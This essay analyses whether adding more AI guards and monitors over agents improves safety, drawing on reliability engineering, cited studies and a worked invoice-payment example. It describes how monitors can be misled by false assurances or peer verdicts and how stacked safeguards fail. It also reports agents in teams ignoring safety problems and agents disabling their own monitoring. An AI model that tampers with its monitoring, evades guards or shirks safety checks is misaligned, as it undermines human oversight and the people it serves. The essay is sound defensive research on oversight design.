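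Mentioning one auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Accuracy fell more consistently when the researchers mentioned two or more auditors and claimed that they had all agreed on the wrong identifier. In one setting, this reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 100% to 23%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. In five of the six combinations without Claude, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and partly recovered with more auditors. This looks more like conformity than shirking, so telling a guard what other guards have concluded is probably riskier than telling it only that they exist.

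Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that the effect of a previous verdict also depends on whether it describes the code as safe or unsafe. They asked language models to look for security flaws in pairs of faulty and repaired functions, with notes from a program that had already analysed the code. Notes that falsely described a missing safety check as present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely described a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

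A payment guard that reads "the bank account has already been confirmed" might accept the assurance in the same way. In Liu and Gao's tests, asking the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Using a separate call to check each note against the code, then showing the auditor which notes were wrong, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

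Extra information can also make a guard too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 4,551 judgments by LLM overseers checking compliance work. Elaborate records of how the work was done made some overseers reject correct work, but didn't make overseers miss more errors. If a company's guards share long explanations, false alarms might therefore be more likely than missed errors.

The best evidence that AI agents leave safety to others comes from an experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). Claude models built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent built it alone, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both targets,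 because catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the safety of the whole system, and when they found a problem they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's job. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so the gap doesn't always grow with capability.

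Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. Telling them to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. The most effective change was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

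Guards may be less prone to this than programmers because checking is their only task. But a company with twenty narrow guards could still have none that checks whether the team as a whole is paying the right bills. It should probably give one guard that job instead of just adding another narrow one.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion. It proves that two agents can avoid diffused responsibility only if one of them decides alone, and that a larger group must choose one member to decide. However, the paper defines diffusion in terms of blame. When every guard has a veto, each could have stopped a bad payment, so responsibility for letting it through is diffused by definition, even if every guard checked it as carefully as possible. The theorem is a good reason to decide in advance who answers for a failure,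 but not to remove the other vetoes.

### Taking more risk because guards exist

Sagan's third premise, *overcompensation*, is about how people respond to feeling safer. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. Four managers at the company that made the boosters had supported delaying the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring, which the cold had also affected.

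This is one interpretation. Other explanations are pressure to launch on schedule, or an engineering culture that had gradually come to accept the risk. Still, the case shows how people can treat having a spare as a reason to go ahead.

A company might do the same with its AI agents, which is dangerous if it takes on more risk than the guards can handle. Suppose a second guard is supposed to cut the share of bad payments that get through from 10% to 1%, and the company responds by raising the limit on each payment from €10,000 to €100,000. If bad payments become ten times as large and the guards perform as promised, the company loses the same amount as before. It may even be better off if it can now pay ten times as much in genuine bills. But if the two guards miss so many of the same bad payments that 5% still get through, its losses rise fivefold.

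Developers sometimes give agents more freedom because a guard exists. For example, the guard in Anthropic's Claude Code lets the agent work with fewer permission prompts. Evidence that developers loosen an agent's limits each time they add another guard is harder to find, so overcompensation is a plausible but unproven risk in systems with many guards.

### How the mechanisms combine

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force to see which of Sagan's three mechanisms could make it backfire. In the basic model, managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, and security rises to the desired level and stays there. He then added the mechanisms one at a time and in combination.

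The first mechanism, which the simulation represents as infiltrators among the guards, made the system backfire. Infiltrators become more common when there are more guards than the managers can control, a limit that stays at ten. Security improves at first, then falls before it reaches its target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which lets in more infiltrators, until they run out of money.

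Shirking alone made the force inefficient but didn't make it backfire. It did make infiltration worse, because managers had to hire more people to get the same protection. This result depends on assuming that each guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%. Ghaffarzadegan found the same pattern with other assumptions as long as effectiveness never approached zero, as it does in Sagan's version.

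Overcompensation alone didn't cause backfire either. It reduced the effect of infiltration, because managers used their risky facilities less once they noticed security had fallen. But when security was good, they kept adding facilities until the guards could barely cope, and a small amount of infiltration could then do serious damage. This happened no matter how weak the attackers were at the start.

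In the simulation, security reached its target with all three mechanisms switched on when managers increased their capacity to control guards as they hired more. The simulation isn't evidence about real guards, human or artificial, because Ghaffarzadegan chose the curves himself. But the advice carries over well to AI systems, where a company that only has time to review the permissions, updates and logs of ten guards shouldn't install thirty.

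Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman also distinguished two kinds of linked failure that need different remedies. In a cascading failure, one part damages another, as when an engine explodes. In a failure with a common external cause, the same outside event damages several parts at once. Using guards with different models or records can help against a common cause, but it does not stop a compromised guard that has permission to switch off the others. To prevent that, the company has to isolate the guards from one another.

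### What calculated reliability leaves out

Guards that share no access and have no information about one another can still be less reliable together than multiplying their individual failure rates suggests. According to Downer, American regulators require each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can test that directly, so engineers measure how often each redundant part fails and multiply the rates.

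Adding guards can make people too quick to dismiss signs that all of them have failed. The airline industry once considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as faulty instruments. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after it flew into volcanic ash. Similarly, if ten guards in an accounts department each miss 10% of bad payments independently, all ten should miss only one in ten billion. Someone who believes that figure might well dismiss a supplier's complaint about a missing payment.

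Parts can also fail in ways their backups weren't designed to handle. In 2005, a Boeing 777 suddenly pitched upwards because an accelerometer, which measures changes in motion, had failed. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had expected a broken one to produce no voltage, and this one produced a high voltage that the computer mishandled. Similarly, a company may have a plan for a guard that crashes but not for one that keeps sending well-formed approvals without reading the payments.

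Maintenance can cause otherwise separate parts to fail together. One airliner had trouble with several engines on the same flight because the same staff had serviced all three and left the seals off their oil lines. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must now have a different person do the same job on each engine. A company could avoid having one engineer update all its guards on the same evening.

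Despite these gaps, airliners generally turn out to be about as safe as regulators predict. Downer attributes this mainly to regulators having extensive records of earlier aircraft and requiring new designs to resemble them closely. Guards for AI agents have no comparable record, and the models inside them change every few months. A calculated miss rate for a set of guards therefore deserves much less trust than a calculated failure rate for an aircraft.

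### Guards that watch guards

Norman added a fourth reason why adding security can reduce it: dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door. AI agents can do something similar. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described agents weakening their own safety monitoring. A guard therefore has to be set up so that the agents it watches cannot tamper with it.

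A company might also want something to watch the guards. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each month of taking over any given guard. With ten guards, the intruder has a 9.6% chance of taking over at least one. A supervising guard that detects 90% of takeovers reduces the chance of an undetected one to about 1%. But the intruder also has a 1% chance of taking over the supervisor, which has power over all ten guards. Adding a second supervisor to watch the first leaves the second unwatched. However many levels the company adds, the top one still has a 1% risk of takeover, and a takeover there can do the most damage.

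Aircraft designers have the same problem with the systems that detect a failed part and switch to its backup. Downer explains that these can't all have backups, because each backup would need another system to manage it. He quotes a 1993 report to American regulators on the parts at the end of this chain: "they just have to work correctly". Engineers hope to make these parts simpler than the ones they manage, but they often become complicated too.

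The chain has to end in something that fails less often than another guard would, and for different reasons. Fixed permissions can fill this role for some actions. For example, the invoice company's bank could refuse any payment above €10,000 to a new account until a named employee confirms it, and the company could prevent agents and guards from changing that setting. Misleading text can't affect such a rule, which is also simple enough to test thoroughly. But somebody has to set it correctly, and it wouldn't stop payment of a duplicate bill for €90.

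A person is usually the last check on decisions that no fixed rule can settle. Downer warns that this can make a system look safer on paper than it is. Regulators assess an aircraft and its crew separately, so a manufacturer that leaves a difficult decision to the pilot no longer has to prove that a machine would get it right. A company that relies on a person should count that person's misses as part of the system's. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A person at the top of the invoice company's system would probably do better deciding a few important matters, such as whether to give a guard new permissions, than reviewing the 198 genuine payments that a single guard might wrongly hold each month.

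## How to test whether the next guard is worth adding

Whether to install another guard is one of the decisions that deserve a person's time, and a company can base it on a test. A guard's *marginal value* is the harm it stops that the existing guards let through, less the harm and lost work it causes. For the invoice team, over a month:

marginal value = (new catches × cost of a bad payment) − (extra genuine payments held × cost of holding one) − running costs − cost of any new failures

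A new catch is a bad payment that goes out without the candidate guard but not with it. The test should weight missed bad payments and wrongly held good ones separately, because paying a €50,000 fraud is far worse than holding a €90 bill for an hour. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in public-safety work, likewise gives each scenario one penalty for missing a real emergency and another for an unwarranted action.

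### Why accuracy isn't enough

A new guard adds value by catching what the existing guards miss, so its own miss rate isn't enough to judge it. Suppose the company's guards let through 50 of 1,000 bad payments in a test. A candidate that catches 950 of the 1,000 adds nothing if it misses the same 50, while one that catches only 100 could add a lot if those include 40 of the 50. The extra cloud rules that Yang tested are a real example of better accuracy that added nothing.

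How often a guard's flags are correct depends heavily on how common harm is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical actions, tests them on a mix in which 8% of cases are harmful, a share meant to be realistic. At that share, if a guard catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, about 89% of its flags are correct, compared with less than 1% in the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day.

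It therefore helps to give every candidate the same number of flags and count the harm each one finds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) made this comparison for agents that report a task as finished when it isn't. When people reviewed the same number of cases from each, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these failures as the best LLM judge.

### Why separate tests don't predict the whole

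A company might test each guard alone and calculate how the full set will perform. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities that such calculations can confuse:

- whether the same kinds of harm get past each safeguard when an attacker works on each one separately
- whether two safeguards fail on the same input
- what gets past the assembled stack when an attacker works on all of it

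They measured all three with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023, and 100 harmful requests. One safeguard was a guard model trained to recognise harmful text. The others included word filters, probes and an added instruction that encouraged the chatbot to refuse.

When attackers worked on each safeguard separately, the same requests tended to succeed. The average correlation between two safeguards, excluding the guard model, was 0.585. This alone doesn't show that the safeguards share a weakness, because two runs of the same attack on the unprotected chatbot had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered, and accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation.

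Two safeguards tested on the same 800 inputs had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any input. A test of several guards should therefore include a run with no guard, to show which guards have any effect.

The assembled stack let through more attacks than expected from testing each safeguard separately. Without the guard model, 47% of attempts had beaten every one of the six remaining safeguards in separate tests, but 57% beat the six together. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so stacking cut the success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the expected 18. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through a smaller share of attempts than its stronger member did alone.

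The estimate was also wrong for harmless requests. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, which gives an estimated false-refusal rate of 0.60. The rate with all seven running together was 0.83. Together they refused 23 requests that none had refused alone, because two of the safeguards change the chatbot's instructions or input, which affects both its answers and what the other safeguards read.

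Guards that only read an action and object to it should be more predictable, since adding one doesn't change what the others see. But they can still affect the rest of a task if the agent tries something else after being blocked.

These exact figures may not apply to current systems, because Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards on small, old chatbots that answered single requests, with no agents or tools. Their second chatbot, Llama-2-7b, refused half of the harmless requests before any safeguards were added and all of them with seven, so its results could not show whether the estimate was too low for that chatbot as well.

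The problem does appear with newer models. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 arrangements of 13 defences on an agent running on Gemini-2.5-Flash. With no defence, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded. One pair of defences cut successful attacks to 0.4% and still let the agent complete 77.5% of the tasks. A stack of four stopped every attack in the fixed set, but the agent completed only 5% of the tasks (2 of 40).

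Of the 38 failures, 30 arose from interactions between the defences, and only 6 matched a failure that one defence caused alone. In a similar case with another stack, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence added marks to the title to show it came from outside, and another then deleted "Help" as though it were an instruction. Reversing the order of the two defences fixed the problem.

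A poor result may therefore come from how a guard is connected. When Chen and colleagues made the four-defence stack preserve information about where each piece of text came from, task completion rose from 5% to 35%, and the fixed set of attacks still failed. Before rejecting a guard, a company should look for such conflicts, repair any it finds, and test the set again.

### Running the test

The test starts with harmful cases that the current guards miss. The invoice company can take some from suppliers' complaints and bank reconciliations, and write others itself. It can also run the candidate guard in "shadow" mode, where it gives verdicts but can't stop anything. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for production systems, warns that disagreements between a shadow guard and the active one are cases to investigate, not error rates. Either guard could be wrong, so a person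 has to label the cases. Comparing verdicts won't reveal bad payments that both guards approve, so the company also needs to check a random sample of approved payments.

The test cases must not contain hints that a guard wouldn't have in real use. On Yang's unfamiliar cases, a DeepSeek judge missed 7 of 87 harmful actions when it saw only the actions, and none when it also saw descriptions that people had written for the test.

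The company then runs the candidate on the missed cases, both alone and as part of the assembled set. It needs to do this several times because "a single run is not a measurement" (*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 2026). In one comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a clear result for Llama-2 after two repetitions, but it disappeared after a third. Automated grading also adds noise. Their grader gave different verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of pairs of identical calls.

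Existing logs can replace some of this work. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays each recorded task up to the first step where the new guard would have acted differently. If there is no such step, the recorded outcome stands. If the guard would have ended the task, only the harm recorded before that point counts. The log therefore has to show when harm occurred. Without that information, the paper's upper limit on harm was as much as 2.5 times higher.

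A log can't show what an agent would have done if a guard had refused its action. In an experiment with 7,200 logged tasks, the log alone wasn't enough to decide whether to approve either of two guards that let the agent retry. Zhao and colleagues saved the state of the system at each point where a guard would have stepped in, and reran only those tasks from there. Their method led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. It assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows about the guard.

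Next, the company measures how many more false alarms the guards raise on ordinary work when the new one is added. It should run the same tasks with and without the new guard and change nothing else. In Bhowmik's test of memory defences, the undefended agent's accuracy ranged from 48.5% on one conversation to 80% on another, so giving the defended agent different questions would have hidden an effect of a few points. Variation between runs alone made a defence that never blocked anything appear to change accuracy on one conversation by nine points.

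If the candidate guard raises the false-alarm rate, it also has to outperform the existing guards with their thresholds lowered to give the same rate. Nearly all of Karne's pairs of monitors failed this kind of comparison.

Finally, the company repeats the test after every model update and on unfamiliar cases, where Yang's rule layer did much worse. When Yang collected the DeepSeek judge's verdicts again with a newer model, the miss rate barely changed, but the false-alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. The prompt had changed somewhat too, so the newer model may not explain all of the difference. Another update could raise the false-alarm rate, and a supplier can change a model without changing its name, so the company should record which version gave each verdict.

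### How many cases are enough

A test with no joint misses doesn't mean that the joint miss rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule for complications they had not yet seen. If none occurs in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule comes from finding the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

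(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the invoice company's guards stop all 300 bad payments in a test, they could still miss 1% of bad payments in real use. With 100 attempts a month, that would let one through each month.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. To keep the chance of missing the harm entirely below 5%, a test needs 299 cases if the true harm rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

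Those numbers assume independent cases. If the company writes 30 fraudulent invoices and makes ten versions of each, the 300 invoices provide less evidence than 300 independent cases would. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each invoice and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 invoices count as about 158 independent cases, and the possible miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation.

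Estimating how many more bad payments a candidate guard would catch can take even more cases, because only the ones the existing guards miss count. If the existing guards miss 5%, the company needs 1,000 bad payments to collect 50 misses. If the candidate then stops 25 of those 50, its true catch rate on such cases could plausibly be from 36% to 64%.

### Why a clean test doesn't rule out a determined attacker

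Testing more cases makes the estimate more precise only for harm that resembles the test cases. That can be enough for accidents, since next month's duplicate bills will probably look like last month's. But a fraudster can look for whatever the guards miss and exploit it repeatedly. Kaur points out that a clean test can't be used to set an upper limit on harm in real use without some reason to think that the real cases resemble the test cases.

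The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, even though the second kind used about a thirtieth as many candidate requests. In Chen and colleagues' study, attacks designed for the full set of defences succeeded in 8 of 100 runs against the pair and 8 of 100 against the stack of four. The larger stack lost nearly all of its useful work without doing better against a prepared attacker.

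A company can hire testers to attack its system, but Kaur argues that a whole campaign counts as one trial, however many attempts it includes, because each attempt builds on the last. The value of a campaign that fails to break the system depends on how well the testers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If they would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If they would instead break 85% of safe ones, it cuts the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate how often they would break unsafe systems by trying their methods on a system already known to be unsafe.

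### One decision for the invoice team

Every figure for the company in this example is invented. The company makes 10,000 payments a month. Two LLM judges read each invoice, purchase order and payment, and either can stop the payment. Twenty bad payments still get through each month:

- 8 are duplicates
- 6 go to false bank details that appear on the invoice itself
- 6 don't match the purchase order, and both judges overlook the mismatch

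A bad payment costs €2,000, and holding a genuine one costs €20 in staff time and delay.

The company considers five changes. A third LLM judge would read the same documents as the other two. A rule layer would compare the payment's fields with the purchase order. A guard with a new source of evidence would check the payment ledger and the bank details the company confirmed when it registered each supplier. A better single guard would replace one of the two judges. Narrower permissions would let the payer send money only to accounts that an employee has confirmed.

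| Change (all figures invented) | Duplicates stopped | False bank details stopped | Mismatches stopped | Extra genuine payments held | Running cost | Value a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third LLM judge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 60 | €300 | €4,500 |
| Rule layer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 | €300 | €8,900 |
| New source of evidence | 7 | 5 | 0 | 120 | €1,000 | €20,600 |
| Better single guard | 0 | 1 | 3 | −20 | €500 | €7,900 |
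| Narrower permissions | 0 | 6 | 0 | 90 | €200 | €10,000 |

The third judge is worth adding if it is the only option, but it is the least valuable of the five. The new source is the most valuable because most of the remaining harm can't be detected from the invoice and the order alone.

The estimates are less exact than they look. Suppose they come from 60 bad payments that the current judges missed, of which the third judge stopped 9 and the guard with the new source stopped 36. With chance variation in those counts, the third judge is worth between about €1,300 and €9,300 a month, and the guard with the new source between about €15,400 and €25,400. The company can safely prefer the guard with the new source, but 60 cases are too few to rank the rule layer against the better judge.

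The harm from each false alarm may also change. If the same few people review every held payment, the 120 extra payments could make them less careful with the rest, as in the model of a tiring reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Requiring approvals from two different sources, as Zanolini did, might hold fewer genuine payments than giving the new guard a veto.

Each change can alter the value of the others. Once the new source is in place, only one payment a month goes to false bank details, so narrower permissions would save €2,000 and cost €2,000. The rule layer would still stop its five mismatches. With both the new source and the rule layer, three bad payments a month remain, one of each kind. The third judge can't detect the duplicate, so it could stop two at most. It would save the company a net €2,500 a month if it stopped both and cost it €1,500 a month if it stopped neither. The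 company would have to test the judge again on the bad payments that the new source and the rule layer miss.

Narrower permissions may still be worth choosing even if their calculated value is zero, because the calculation is based on past fraud. A fraudster might find a way to mislead the guards, but the payer still couldn't send money to an unconfirmed account, so the fraudster would have to get past the employee who confirms accounts.

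Some evidence suggests that agents need such limits. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires, especially after a temporary failure, and that prompt instructions then help only a little. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small Qwen model to use less authority, which cut its errors of this kind from 4.56% to 0.79%. They conclude that training adds a layer of control but can't replace permission checks outside the model.

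An agent with limited tools can also do most of its useful work. On a second benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study, an agent with a restricted set of tools completed 80% of ordinary tasks with a quarter of the usual tokens, and none of 20 attacks succeeded. With so few attacks, the true attack success rate could be as high as 14%.
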